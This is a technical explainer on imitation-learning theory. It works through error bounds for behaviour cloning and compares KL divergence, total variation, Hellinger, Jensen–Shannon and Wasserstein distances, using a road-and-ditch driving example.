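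The side-by-side argument shows why no square root is needed. The expert and the learner can share the same randomness in their choice of actions as well as in the environment. In any given state, their actions can then be made to differ with probability equal to the total variation distance, and averaging that probability over the expert's states gives ε. The threshold argument is looser because it treats every bad state as a certain mistake and counts the full δ for every good state, even where the learner and the expert agree almost perfectly.

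These bounds treat harmless disagreement with the expert the same as harmful disagreement. If the expert passes the tree on the left and right equally often, a learner that always goes left has an error of 0.5 but loses nothing. Syed and Schapire motivate their second bound with an expert who picks at random between two equally good actions in every state. But at ε = 0.5 that bound is at least 2T³, far above T, the most any policy could lose. A learner that also goes left half the time has zero total variation distance from the expert at the tree. However, matching an expert's probabilities takes more data than matching a single fixed action, and Rajaraman and colleagues need a different argument to show that random experts are not much harder to imitate.

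### Tasks without a fixed end

Many papers discount future costs instead of fixing a horizon. The cost at step t has weight γ^(t−1), where γ is slightly below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 200 for γ = 0.995. Equivalently, the run stops after each step with probability 1−γ, so it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This average length takes the place of T.

The first-mistake argument needs only small changes. A mistake at step t can spoil everything from there on, which has a total weight of γ^(t−1)/(1−γ). Multiplying by ε_t and summing over all steps gives

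discounted cost gap ≤ ε/(1−γ)²,

where ε is now an average of the ε_t with the same weights, so that early steps count for more. For the learner that never leaves the ditch, with ε = 0.001, the exact discounted cost is 9.1 at γ = 0.99 and 33.4 at γ = 0.995, against bounds of 10 and 40. These costs are higher than the 4.9 and 18.8 for fixed runs of 100 and 200 steps because the lengths now vary, and the long runs add more than the short ones save.

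*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) derives the discounted bound in stages, which shows where each factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from. The derivation starts with the total variation distance between the two policies' actions, averaged over the expert's states. The distance between the policies' distributions over states and actions can be up to 1/(1−γ) times as large, because differences in action accumulate into differences in state. Bounding the difference in total reward adds another factor of 1/(1−γ), because rewards add up over the whole run. The final bound also includes a factor of 2R_max, the width of the reward range from −R_max to R_max. This factor is 1 here because the costs span a range of 1.

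Another short proof appears in the lecture slides of Kakade and Sun, in *Imitation Learning*. It stays on the expert's path throughout. In each state along the path, one compares the expert's action with the learner's, assuming in both cases that the learner takes control from the next step. The weighted sum of these differences is exactly the cost gap, a fact known as the performance difference lemma. Each difference can be as large as 1/(1−γ), because a learner in control after its own mistake may never recover. (Ross and colleagues put the expert in control after the mistake instead, which gives a bound linear in T for tasks where the expert could recover quickly, provided that one measures the error on the learner's own states.)

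A discount factor is one of several ways to replace T with a shorter effective horizon. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) also mentions the time a system takes to forget its starting point and the time for which one mistake can propagate. Suppose a tow truck patrols the road, so that no swerve costs more than 5. Over 10,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the learner swerves at most 10 times on average. Its expected cost is then at most 50, compared with 9,001 for the learner that stays in the ditch.

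## What does the KL divergence between trajectory distributions measure?

The bounds so far start from the learner's mistakes in single states and assume the worst case for what follows. Another approach is to compare complete runs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions as a natural measure of imitation. The KL divergence suits behaviour cloning particularly well because training with log loss already minimises it in one direction.

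The KL divergence between trajectory distributions measures how easily an observer can tell the expert from the learner by watching one of them drive. Each action shifts the odds toward the policy that is more likely to take it. When the expert is driving, the forward KL is the average amount by which a whole run raises the natural logarithm of the odds that the driver is the expert. The reverse KL is the same quantity for the learner when the learner is driving. The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A difference between the policies can be easy to see and have no effect on performance, so a claim about performance needs a further step.

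### The dynamics cancel

The expert in the road-and-ditch example has been perfect until now, but here it makes occasional mistakes so that the divergence is finite in both directions. At each step, it swerves with probability 0.001 if it is on the road and returns with probability 0.999 if it is in the ditch. The learner swerves with probability 0.01 and returns with probability 0.01. Every run starts on the road and lasts 100 steps, and each step in the ditch costs 1.

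If we divide the expert's probability for a trajectory by the learner's, every factor that belongs to the environment appears above and below the line and cancels. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product of action probabilities into a sum:

ln( P^π*(τ) / P^π̂(τ) ) = Σ ln( π*(a_t|s_t) / π̂(a_t|s_t) ), summed over the steps t = 1 to T.

We can calculate this log-ratio for a recorded run without knowing the dynamics. For a run that stays on the road the whole time, it is 100 × ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.9 in favour of the expert. If the vehicle swerves at step 50 and stays in the ditch to the end, each of the last 50 steps contributes ln(0.001/0.99) = −6.9, and the total is −347, which is overwhelming evidence that the learner was driving.

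The cancellation requires the same action to have the same effects for both policies, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) state in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. If the expert and the learner have different bodies, the transition probabilities differ, and the log-ratio keeps extra terms for that difference.

### Whose states enter the average

The forward KL is the average of this log-ratio over the expert's runs. At step t, we can average first over the actions that the expert might take in its current state. This gives the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in that state. Averaging over the states that the expert reaches at step t, and adding up the steps, gives

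KL(P^π* ‖ P^π̂) = Σ E[ KL( π*(·|s_t) ‖ π̂(·|s_t) ) ], with s_t from the expert's runs.

This is the chain rule for the KL divergence. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) states it for any sequence of random variables. The earlier example with two coins was a simple case because every flip added the same 0.511. In driving, the action distributions at each step depend on where the vehicle is, so the KL can vary between steps. The sum equals T times the per-step KL averaged over the expert's state distribution, d^π*.

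The reverse KL has the same form, with the learner in the expert's place throughout:

KL(P^π̂ ‖ P^π*) = Σ E[ KL( π̂(·|s_t) ‖ π*(·|s_t) ) ], with s_t from the learner's runs.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove this as an exact equality in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, use it as the target when training a small language model to imitate a larger one. Swapping the two distributions therefore changes both the comparison within each state and which states are included. The change of states matters more for compounding error, because only the reverse KL includes the states the learner reaches through its own mistakes.

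### What log loss minimises

The relation between log loss and forward KL in a single state carries over to whole runs:

KL(P^π* ‖ P^π̂) = E[ Σ ln π*(a_t|s_t) ] − E[ Σ ln π̂(a_t|s_t) ], both averaged over the expert's runs.

The first part is minus the total entropy of the expert's actions, and the second, including its minus sign, is the learner's expected log loss over a run. The policy with the lowest expected log loss therefore also has the lowest forward KL. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, note that the same equivalence holds for language models trained to predict the next token.

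In the example, the log loss on a large set of held-out demonstrations would be 0.0192 per step. The entropy of the expert's own actions accounts for 0.0079 of this, and the forward KL accounts for the other 0.0113. An engineer sees only the total unless the expert's action probabilities are known. If the expert is deterministic, the entropy is zero and the forward KL is T times the per-step log loss.

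Demonstrations do not allow a similar calculation of the reverse KL, because they contain neither states from the learner's runs nor the probability that the expert would take the learner's actions in those states. Osa and colleagues therefore considered the reverse KL hard to minimise, and in 2018 they knew of no imitation method that did so exactly. If the expert can be queried, as may be the case when it is another computer program, both can be obtained. Liu and colleagues prove that the expert's own runs can then be enough to learn a policy with low reverse KL, given limits on how far the policies' probabilities differ.

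### A hundred steps on the road

By the chain rule, each of the two divergences in the example equals the number of steps on the road times the KL per road step, plus the number of steps in the ditch times the KL per ditch step. The rows below show both calculations.

| Direction | Steps on road | KL per road step | Steps in ditch | KL per ditch step | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, over the expert's runs | 99.9 | 0.0067 | 0.099 | 4.59 | 1.13 |
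| Reverse, over the learner's runs | 71.7 | 0.0141 | 28.3 | 6.78 | 193 |

The expert is in the ditch with probability 0.001 at every step after the first, so it spends 0.099 steps per run there on average. For the learner, the probability of being in the ditch at the next step is 0.01 plus 0.98 times the probability at the current step. This probability starts at zero and reaches 0.43 by step 100, so the learner spends 28.3 steps per run in the ditch on average.

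The per-step divergence in the ditch is similar in the two directions, 4.59 and 6.78. The totals differ by a factor of 171 mainly because the learner spends 286 times as long in the ditch as the expert. On average, watching one run of the expert multiplies an observer's odds by three, while watching one run of the learner multiplies them by e¹⁹³.

Now suppose we repair the learner's behaviour in the ditch, so that it returns with probability 0.999 as the expert does, but leave its swerving unchanged. Its expected time in the ditch falls from 28.3 steps to 0.98, and the reverse KL falls from 193 to 1.4. The forward KL falls only from 1.13 to 0.67, because it weights errors in the ditch by how often the expert is there, which is only occasionally. A set of ten demonstrations has a 37% chance of containing no step in the ditch, in which case the training loss is the same for the original and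 repaired learners.

Some proofs bound the reverse KL using the expert's states instead of the learner's. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a factor C such that the learner is never more than C times as likely as the expert to be in any state at any step. The reverse KL is then at most C times the sum of the same per-step divergences averaged over the expert's states, which is 2.1 nats here. But C has to be about 432, because at step 100 the learner is in the ditch with probability 0.43 and the expert with probability 0.001. The bound is therefore about 900 nats, almost entirely because of C, which represents covariate shift.

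### Covering every option or choosing one

If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, both divergences reach their minimum of zero at that policy. Osa and colleagues describe training as a projection when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy: training picks the nearest policy that the learner can represent. Which policy is nearest depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

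Minimising the forward KL gives the moment projection, or M-projection. It has this name because, for policies whose trajectory probabilities are proportional to exp(w·φ(τ)), it makes the learner's average features equal the expert's. Here φ(τ) is a list of features of the trajectory τ, and w is a list of adjustable weights. The gradient of the expected log-likelihood with respect to w is the expert's average features minus the learner's, and this gradient is zero at the optimum.

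For a bell curve, the features are a quantity and its square, so the fitted curve has the expert's mean and variance. Suppose the expert passes a tree one metre to the left or right, equally often, and stays within about ten centimetres of those two paths. The fitted curve is centred on the tree with a standard deviation of one metre. It covers both of the expert's paths, but it also sends the vehicle within half a metre of the tree's centre in 38% of runs.

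Minimising the reverse KL gives the information projection, or I-projection. A narrow bell curve around the left-hand path has a reverse KL of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the expert's probability there is half the learner's. The same curve has a very large forward KL because it gives almost no probability to the right-hand path. The curve centred on the tree has a large reverse KL because it often produces paths that the expert hardly ever takes.

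Ke and colleagues checked this preference on problems small enough to compare every available policy exactly. In one of them, the expert chooses between actions a and b with equal probability and never takes c. The learner can always take a, always take b, or mix all three, taking c most often. Minimising the forward KL selects the mixture, because each of the other two policies never takes one of the expert's actions. Minimising the reverse KL selects one of the policies that always takes a or always takes b. On a three-by-three grid whose centre square was undesirable, the policy with the lowest forward KL fell between the expert's two routes, while the policy with the lowest reverse KL followed one of them.

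Ke and colleagues argue that one good route is enough for many robot tasks, which favours the reverse KL. Their argument is about which imperfect policy to prefer when no perfect one is available. It gives no reason to expect that the reverse KL can be measured from demonstrations alone, and they identify the forward KL as the only divergence they study that can be measured.

### From divergence to cost

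The total cost C(τ) of a run lies between 0 and T. The cost gap is the sum of (P^π̂(τ) − P^π*(τ)) × C(τ) over all trajectories. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the constant T/2 from every cost leaves the gap unchanged. The adjusted costs lie between −T/2 and T/2, and hence

cost gap ≤ (T/2) × Σ |P^π̂(τ) − P^π*(τ)| = T × TV(P^π*, P^π̂).

Pinsker's inequality then replaces the total variation distance with the KL divergence:

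cost gap ≤ T × √(KL/2).

Laskey and colleagues use these two steps to bound the shift term, the extra loss a learner incurs on its own states. Their bound has the reverse KL under the square root. Total variation distance is symmetric, so either direction of the KL gives a valid bound, and the smaller one gives the tighter bound.

In the example, the forward KL gives a bound of 75 and the reverse KL gives 982, on a task whose maximum cost is 100. The actual gap is 28.2. Part of the slack in the forward bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, since the exact total variation distance of 0.63 would give a bound of 63. Most of that distance comes from the single trajectory that never leaves the road, which has probability 0.905 under the expert and 0.366 under the learner. The rest of the slack comes from allowing a cost difference of 100 whenever the runs differ, although the learner typically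 drives properly for a while before it swerves.

The forward KL contains no term for the learner's states, but it can still limit the harm done there because probabilities add up to 1. A learner that often ends up in the ditch must give less probability to the runs that stay on the road, and this increases the forward KL.

### Why the exponent 1.5 is no escape from T²

Let ε now stand for the per-step KL averaged over the expert's states. By the chain rule the forward KL is exactly Tε, and the bound becomes

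cost gap ≤ T × √(Tε/2) = T^1.5 × √(ε/2).

The divergence grows only linearly with the horizon when ε is fixed. Xu, Yuan and Zhan find that the effect of limited data also grows linearly. When they bound the log-ratio at every step, having only n training sequences contributes a term of order T/n to the forward KL, and they prove that no learner can avoid the factor T in general. Any growth beyond T therefore comes from converting the divergence into cost. The table shows both kinds of growth for the learner that seldom returns.

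| Steps (T) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Cost gap | Bound from forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 62 | 9.1 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 193 | 28.2 | 75 |
| 200 | 2.26 | 513 | 75.2 | 213 |

Doubling the task's length doubles the forward KL and multiplies the bound by about 2.8, which is 2^1.5. The cost gap grows by a factor of 3.5 at the first doubling and 2.7 at the last. The reverse KL grows at almost the same rate as the gap, because nearly all of the reverse KL is proportional to the time the learner spends in the ditch.

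The bound T^1.5 × √(ε/2) grows more slowly with T than Ross and Bagnell's T²ε, but it also shrinks more slowly as ε falls. With the same ε in both formulas, T^1.5 × √(ε/2) is smaller only when Tε is above 1/2, and both bounds then exceed half of the maximum cost. T²ε is therefore the smaller bound for any learner good enough to be useful.

With a deterministic expert, we can also obtain T²ε from the KL divergence by leaving out Pinsker's inequality. Any run in which the learner departs from such an expert has probability zero under the expert, so the total variation distance is simply the probability that the learner ever departs. Foster and colleagues work with this probability as well, and show that a bounded relative of the KL divergence is at least as large. In terms of the forward KL, the probability is at most 1 − e^(−KL), which is less than the KL itself. Hence

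cost gap ≤ T × (1 − e^(−Tε)) ≤ T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the chain rule and the other from converting the divergence to cost. For the learner that errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns, this gives a bound of 9.5 over 100 steps. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 22, and the actual cost is 4.9.

When the expert acts at random, T²ε can fail to bound the cost gap if ε is measured as KL. For example, consider a 100-step run with a single choice, made at the first step, between two branches. One branch costs 1 at every step, including the first, and the other costs nothing. The expert takes the costly branch with probability 0.5 and the learner with probability 0.51, so the cost gap is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The forward KL for the whole run is 0.0002, which makes T²ε only 0.02, while Pinsker's bound is almost exactly 1.

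The square root is necessary because a small difference δ between two probabilities near 1/2 adds only about 2δ² to the KL divergence. Rajaraman and colleagues' T²ε bound for random experts is still correct because their ε is a total variation distance. At the fork, this distance averages 0.0001 per step, so their bound is also 1.

### A bound for discounted tasks

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove a bound of this kind for discounted tasks with rewards between −R_max and R_max. If the per-step KL, averaged over the expert's discounted state distribution, is at most ε, then the expert's value exceeds the learner's by at most 2√2 × R_max × √ε/(1−γ)². For costs between 0 and 1 this becomes

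discounted cost gap ≤ √(2ε)/(1−γ)².

The proof follows the stages of the same authors' 2019 derivation and adds Pinsker's inequality. They use a weaker form of the inequality, TV ≤ √(2 KL), which doubles the bound, and apply it separately in each state, which makes the dependence on the horizon worse than necessary.

The cost at step t depends only on the run up to that step, so we can apply Pinsker's inequality to the whole initial segment. The chain rule gives the divergence of that segment as the sum of its per-step terms. Averaging over t with the discount weights then yields

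discounted cost gap ≤ √(ε/2)/(1−γ)^1.5.

Xu, Li and Yu support their exponent of 2 with an example. In the starting state, the expert takes the better of two actions with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. Each action leads to a state the agent never leaves. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the gap between the learner's and the expert's expected discounted costs is 4.95. Their theorem gives a bound of 148, which is more than the largest possible gap of 100, while the version with exponent 1.5 gives 7.4.

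They observe that the gap in this example equals a constant times ε/(1−γ)², and conclude that quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. But their theorem has √ε in place of ε. Each run contains only one real decision, so ε is proportional to 1−γ, and the gap grows only in proportion to 1/(1−γ) as γ approaches 1. The example therefore does not show that a gap of order √ε/(1−γ)² can occur, and the bound with exponent 1.5 rules out such a gap for long horizons.

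### Above two nats

If the KL divergence exceeds 2, √(KL/2) exceeds 1 and Pinsker's bound exceeds T. The bound is then uninformative, because the total cost of a run is never more than T. In the example, the forward KL passes 2 at 178 steps. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), never gives a bound on TV above 1, but at 200 steps it still allows a gap of 189, while the actual gap is 75.

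Beyond this range, a larger divergence does not always mean a larger cost. Suppose two policies keep to the road and differ only in which half of a wide lane they use. At each step the expert chooses the left half with probability 0.99, and the learner chooses the right half with probability 0.99. The forward KL is 4.5 nats per step, or 450 over 100 steps, but the cost gap is zero if both halves are equally good. The learner in the ditch has a forward KL of only 1.13 but a cost gap of 28.

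The reverse KL can also rise without any change in the learner. If the expert returned from the ditch with probability 0.999999 instead of 0.999, the learner would still spend 28.3 steps there, but the reverse KL would double from 193 to about 387 because the expert would be much less likely to stay. As the expert's probability of staying approaches zero, the reverse KL grows without limit.

### Comparing single steps instead of whole runs

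We can also compare the policies by how often each combination of state and action occurs across all the steps of their runs, ignoring the order. Ke and colleagues prefer these average state-action distributions because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with T, so estimating their probabilities takes a great many samples. The road-and-ditch task has 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs of 100 steps, but only four combinations of state and action.

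They prove that the divergence between the average distributions is never larger than the one between the trajectory distributions. An observer who sees one randomly chosen step has less evidence than one who sees the whole run. For the KL divergence, the difference between the two values is the average evidence that the rest of the run would add once that step is known. In the example, going from the trajectory distributions to the average ones lowers the forward KL from 1.13 to 0.34 and the reverse KL from 193 to 3.3.

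This loss of information helps in estimating cost, because the expected total cost is T times the average cost per step, which depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs. The cost gap is therefore at most T times the total variation distance between the average distributions. In the example that distance is 0.288, so the bound is 28.8, close to the actual gap of 28.2. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the forward KL divergence of 0.34 gives a looser bound of 41, which is still tighter than the bound of 75 from whole trajectories.

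Xu, Li and Yu use the same argument to analyse generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trains the learner to make them indistinguishable. They prove that if the divergence between the average distributions is at most ε, the cost gap is at most of order √ε/(1−γ), which is linear in the effective horizon. They add that this bound does not make GAIL better than behaviour cloning overall.

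In the example, ε is 0.0113 if it is defined as the per-step KL that behaviour cloning minimises, and 0.34, about 30 times as large, if it is defined as the forward KL between the average distributions. The larger value already includes the effect of the learner's time in the ditch. By Ke and colleagues' inequality, it can be up to T times the per-step KL, and substituting that limit into the linear bound brings back the exponent of 1.5 on T.

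Measuring the average distributions also requires runs of the learner, which behaviour cloning does not collect. Even with such runs, the divergence is hard to estimate. Ke and colleagues train a network to tell the two sets of samples apart, and with unlimited samples the resulting estimate is never too high. In their tests, the estimates of the forward KL were often far too low for the policies that ranked best by those estimates.

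## Why does the divergence become infinite when the supports differ?

The expert in the last example swerved once per thousand steps on the road, which kept the KL divergence finite in both directions. Suppose instead that it never swerves, as in the original road-and-ditch task, while the learner still swerves with probability 0.01. Over 100 steps, the forward KL is about 1.0 nat, but the reverse KL is infinite.

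Each outcome x adds P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) to KL(P ‖ Q). If P(x) is positive and Q(x) shrinks towards zero, this term grows without limit. If Q(x) is zero and P(x) is positive, however small, the divergence is infinite by definition. An outcome with P(x) = 0 adds nothing, whatever the value of Q(x).

P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. When there are finitely many outcomes, this means that the support of P lies inside the support of Q, and KL(P ‖ Q) is finite exactly when this holds. When there are infinitely many outcomes, absolute continuity is still necessary but not sufficient. For example, a distribution with very heavy tails can have an infinite KL divergence from a normal distribution even when the support of both is the whole real line.

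The KL divergence can be large even when the supports are the same. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means are a distance μ apart. Both have the whole real line as their support, and the KL divergence between them is μ²/2, which grows without limit as μ increases.

### Which policy rules out what

The expert that never swerves has only one possible run, and the learner produces that run with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. The forward KL is therefore −ln 0.366 = 1.005. The other 63.4% of the learner's runs contain a swerve, and these runs have probability zero under the expert, so the reverse KL is infinite. If the learner swerved on average once in a billion steps, the forward KL would fall to 0.0000001, but the reverse KL would still be infinite, even though about one run in ten million would contain a swerve.

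In the opposite case, the learner never swerves, while the expert swerves with probability 0.001 and returns with probability 0.999, as in the last section. About 9.5% of the expert's runs contain a swerve, and these runs have probability zero under the learner, so the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL is only 0.10. The learner is better than the expert, with an expected cost of 0 compared with 0.099.

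A mismatch affects the divergence only in states that the first-named policy reaches. If the expert never leaves the road, the actions that the learner rules out in the ditch do not affect the forward KL. The reverse KL remains infinite if we compare average state-action distributions instead of whole trajectories, because the learner gives the combination of "road" and "swerve" positive probability and the expert gives it zero.

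Ke and colleagues argue for the reverse KL, and the cases where each divergence is infinite add a safety reason to prefer it. If the expert passes the tree on either side equally often, a learner that always goes left is safe, but its forward KL is infinite. A learner that goes left, right or straight ahead with equal probability hits the tree a third of the time, yet its forward KL is only ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, while its reverse KL is infinite.

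A neural network that outputs action probabilities normally assigns every action at least a small probability, which keeps the forward KL finite during training. Engineers often then run the policy greedily, so that it always takes its most probable action and every other action has zero probability. If the expert sometimes takes different actions in the same state, the forward KL from the expert to the greedy policy is infinite, even if the training loss was low.

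### Exact actions and assumed noise

Deterministic policies usually have different supports when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. If the expert always steers at 5.00 degrees and the learner at 5.01, each gives probability 1 to an angle that the other gives probability zero. The KL divergence is therefore infinite in both directions, as it would be if the learner steered at 15 degrees.

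If only the learner is random, the KL divergence is still infinite in both directions. A bell curve gives probability zero to any single angle, including the one at its centre, so the forward KL from a deterministic expert is infinite. The reverse KL is infinite because the learner almost always picks an angle that the expert never picks. Wang and Yang (2026) warn in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* that a deterministic continuous target "is not interchangeable with a smooth density".

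Log loss can hide this, because software computes it from the height of the learner's curve at the recorded angle, which is finite. For a curve centred exactly on the expert's action, the loss is −1.4 per step with a width of 0.1 and −6.0 with a width of 0.001, and it falls without limit as the curve narrows. Measuring the same angles in radians instead of degrees also lowers the loss by 4.05, so Wang and Yang keep the units fixed in every comparison.

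The usual way to get a finite KL is to give both policies bell-curve noise with the same standard deviation σ. If their average actions differ by d, the general formula for two bell curves, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives for any number of dimensions, reduces to

KL = d²/(2σ²) per step, in either direction.

The table applies this to 100-step runs of policies whose average actions differ by 0.01 in every state. The third column gives the bound from Pinsker's inequality, T × √(KL/2), for a task where the total cost of a run is at most 100.

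| Noise σ | Total KL (nats) | Bound on the cost gap | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 500 | 0.999999 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

The gap between the average actions is the same in every row. If the noise is real, for instance because a motor never executes a command exactly, we can measure σ, and the KL describes how distinguishable the two policies are. If σ is only a modelling choice, the KL is the squared error multiplied by 1/(2σ²), so the analyst can get almost any value by choosing σ.

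The difference in noise levels can affect the KL divergence more than the gap between average actions does. If the expert's σ is 0.001 and the learner's is 0.1, then over 100 steps the forward KL is about 410 and the reverse KL about 499,000, even if their average actions are identical. Adding the gap of 0.01 raises the forward KL by 0.5 (about 0.1%) and the reverse KL by 5,000 (about 1%).

### What an infinite value means

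An infinite reverse KL means that an observer who watches one run could, for some of the learner's runs, be certain that the learner was driving. In the example, the first swerve is proof, because the expert never swerves. The 36.6% of the learner's runs without a swerve each shift the odds towards the expert by a factor of 2.7. The average of the log-odds is infinite because some runs contribute an infinite value, and it would still be infinite if only one run in ten million contained a swerve.

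An infinite value therefore doesn't mean that the learner performs badly. The cost gap is still at most T, but the bound T × √(KL/2) is infinite, so it gives no information. If the KL is infinite in only one direction, the other direction may still give a useful bound. With the expert that never swerves, the forward KL of 1.005 limits the cost gap to 100 × (1 − e^(−1.005)), or about 63.

An infinite divergence also doesn't distinguish harmless deviations from fatal ones. If the expert always keeps to the left half of the wide lane and the learner moves to the right half on 1% of steps, the forward KL is again 1.005 and the reverse KL is infinite. Both values are the same for a learner that swerves into the ditch on 1% of its steps on the road and never comes back.

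### Distances with an upper limit

Total variation distance is always between 0 and 1, so it stays usable when the supports differ. The squared Hellinger distance has the same range. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* introduces it because an infinite KL is a problem in many imitation settings, and defines it as

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) Q(x)).

The squared Hellinger distance doesn't divide by a probability, so it stays finite even when the supports differ. It is never larger than the total variation distance or the KL divergence, and total variation is never larger than √(2H²). Guarantees in Hellinger distance are central to recent work on how behaviour cloning's error grows with the horizon.

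The Jensen–Shannon divergence keeps the logarithm but compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so neither P/M nor Q/M exceeds 2 and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693. (*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* omits the factors of ½, which doubles the maximum.) Ke and colleagues show that GAIL, the adversarial method from the last section, minimises an estimate of this divergence, apart from an entropy term.

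All three reach their maximum once the supports don't overlap, no matter how different the outcomes are. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the total variation distance between two exact values is 1 unless they are equal, so an error of 0.01 degrees scores the same as an error of 10 degrees.

Total variation, squared Hellinger distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence approach their maximum values over long runs even when the supports overlap. For the learner that swerves with probability 0.01 at each step, lengthening the run from 100 to 1,000 steps raises total variation from 0.634 to 0.99996, squared Hellinger distance from 0.395 to 0.993, and Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.296 to 0.693. The forward KL keeps growing in proportion to the length, from 1.005 to 10.05.

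A total variation distance of 1 gives only the trivial bound, a cost gap of at most T. Improving this bound requires knowing more about the costs. Xu, Yuan and Zhan note that the total variation distance determines the largest gap over all bounded rewards for whole trajectories. If the total cost of each run could be any number from 0 to T, some choice of costs would make the gap exactly T times that distance.

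### How far apart the outcomes are

The Wasserstein distance uses the extra information. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In an example from *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), one distribution always gives 0 and the other always gives 10, so all the probability must move 10 units and the distance is 10. For the bell curves in the earlier table, the distance is 0.01 per step whatever the value of σ.

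The next table compares the measures. For whole runs, the distance between two trajectories is the number of steps at which one vehicle is on the road and the other is in the ditch. The expert never swerves, and both learners swerve with probability 0.01.

| Comparison | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner returns at once, 100 steps | 1.005 | ∞ | 0.634 | 0.395 | 0.296 | 0.98 steps |
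| Learner returns with probability 0.01, 100 steps | 1.005 | ∞ | 0.634 | 0.395 | 0.296 | 28.3 steps |
| Exact steering at 5.00° and 5.01° | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.01° |
| Exact steering at 5.00° and 15.00° | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 10° |

Only the Wasserstein distance differs between the two learners. The expert has only one possible trajectory, so every other measure depends only on how often the learner reproduces it, not on what happens after the learner departs from it. The Wasserstein distances of 0.98 and 28.3 equal the cost gaps only because the chosen distance between trajectories counts the same steps as the cost does. More generally, if the total cost changes by at most L per unit of distance between trajectories, the cost gap is at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

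This sensitivity to distance also helps with training. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) considers points spread evenly along a vertical line segment and a second segment parallel to it, a distance θ away. As θ shrinks to zero, the Wasserstein distance does too, but the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences and total variation stay the same until the segments coincide, when they drop to zero. A training method that lowers the loss in small steps therefore can't use them to determine which way to move the segment.

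The Wasserstein distance requires a metric, which has to set, for instance, how many degrees of steering are equivalent to a metre of position. The metric can be misleading where a small change in state greatly changes the outcome. If the expert drives 10 centimetres from the edge of a cliff, a learner that drives 11 centimetres further out goes over the edge, but its Wasserstein distance from the expert in position is only 0.11 metres.

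Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for single actions. If the data-collecting policy never takes some action, there are policies arbitrarily close to it in Wasserstein distance that sometimes do. The KL divergence from a new policy to the data-collecting policy is finite only if the new policy never takes such actions either. The paper studies reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, where actions outside the data are dangerous because the algorithm may greatly overestimate their value.

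### What recordings reveal about the support

All of this assumes that we know which actions the expert never takes. One recorded action to which the learner assigns zero probability is enough to show that the forward KL is infinite. But no number of recordings can show that the reverse KL is infinite unless we know something else about the expert, because an action missing from the recordings may still be possible.

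Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 steps on the road and no swerve. Each expert in the table fits these data and would return from the ditch immediately. The learner swerves with probability 0.01 and also returns immediately.

| Expert's swerve probability | Chance of no swerve in 1,000 steps | Reverse KL over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 1.4 |
| One in a million | 99.9% | 8.1 |
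| One in a trillion | Almost 100% | 21.8 |
| 0 | 100% | ∞ |

The learner's cost is 0.98 in every row. More data would make the first rows less plausible, but in practice it could not distinguish between the last two.

Steering angles are continuous, so two sets of demonstrations from the same driver will share almost no exact values if the angles are recorded precisely enough. Treating each set as a distribution supported only on its recorded values would give an infinite KL divergence in both directions, although the same policy produced both. Any finite estimate therefore relies on a model of what happens between the recorded points. Zhang and colleagues, who call estimating the support a nontrivial problem, train a network to turn random points from a ball into actions like those in the data. They treat the set of actions it can produce from that ball as the support.

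### Making the value finite

Smoothing replaces zeros with small positive probabilities, commonly by adding a fixed amount to every count before dividing by the total. If 1,000 steps contain no swerve, adding 1 to each of the two counts gives an estimated swerve probability of about 0.001 and a reverse KL of 1.4 nats. Adding 0.01 instead gives a reverse KL of 5.9 nats. Each tenfold reduction in the estimated probability adds about 2.3 nats, which is ln 10 times the learner's expected number of swerves. The result therefore depends on the constant the analyst chose as well as on the data.

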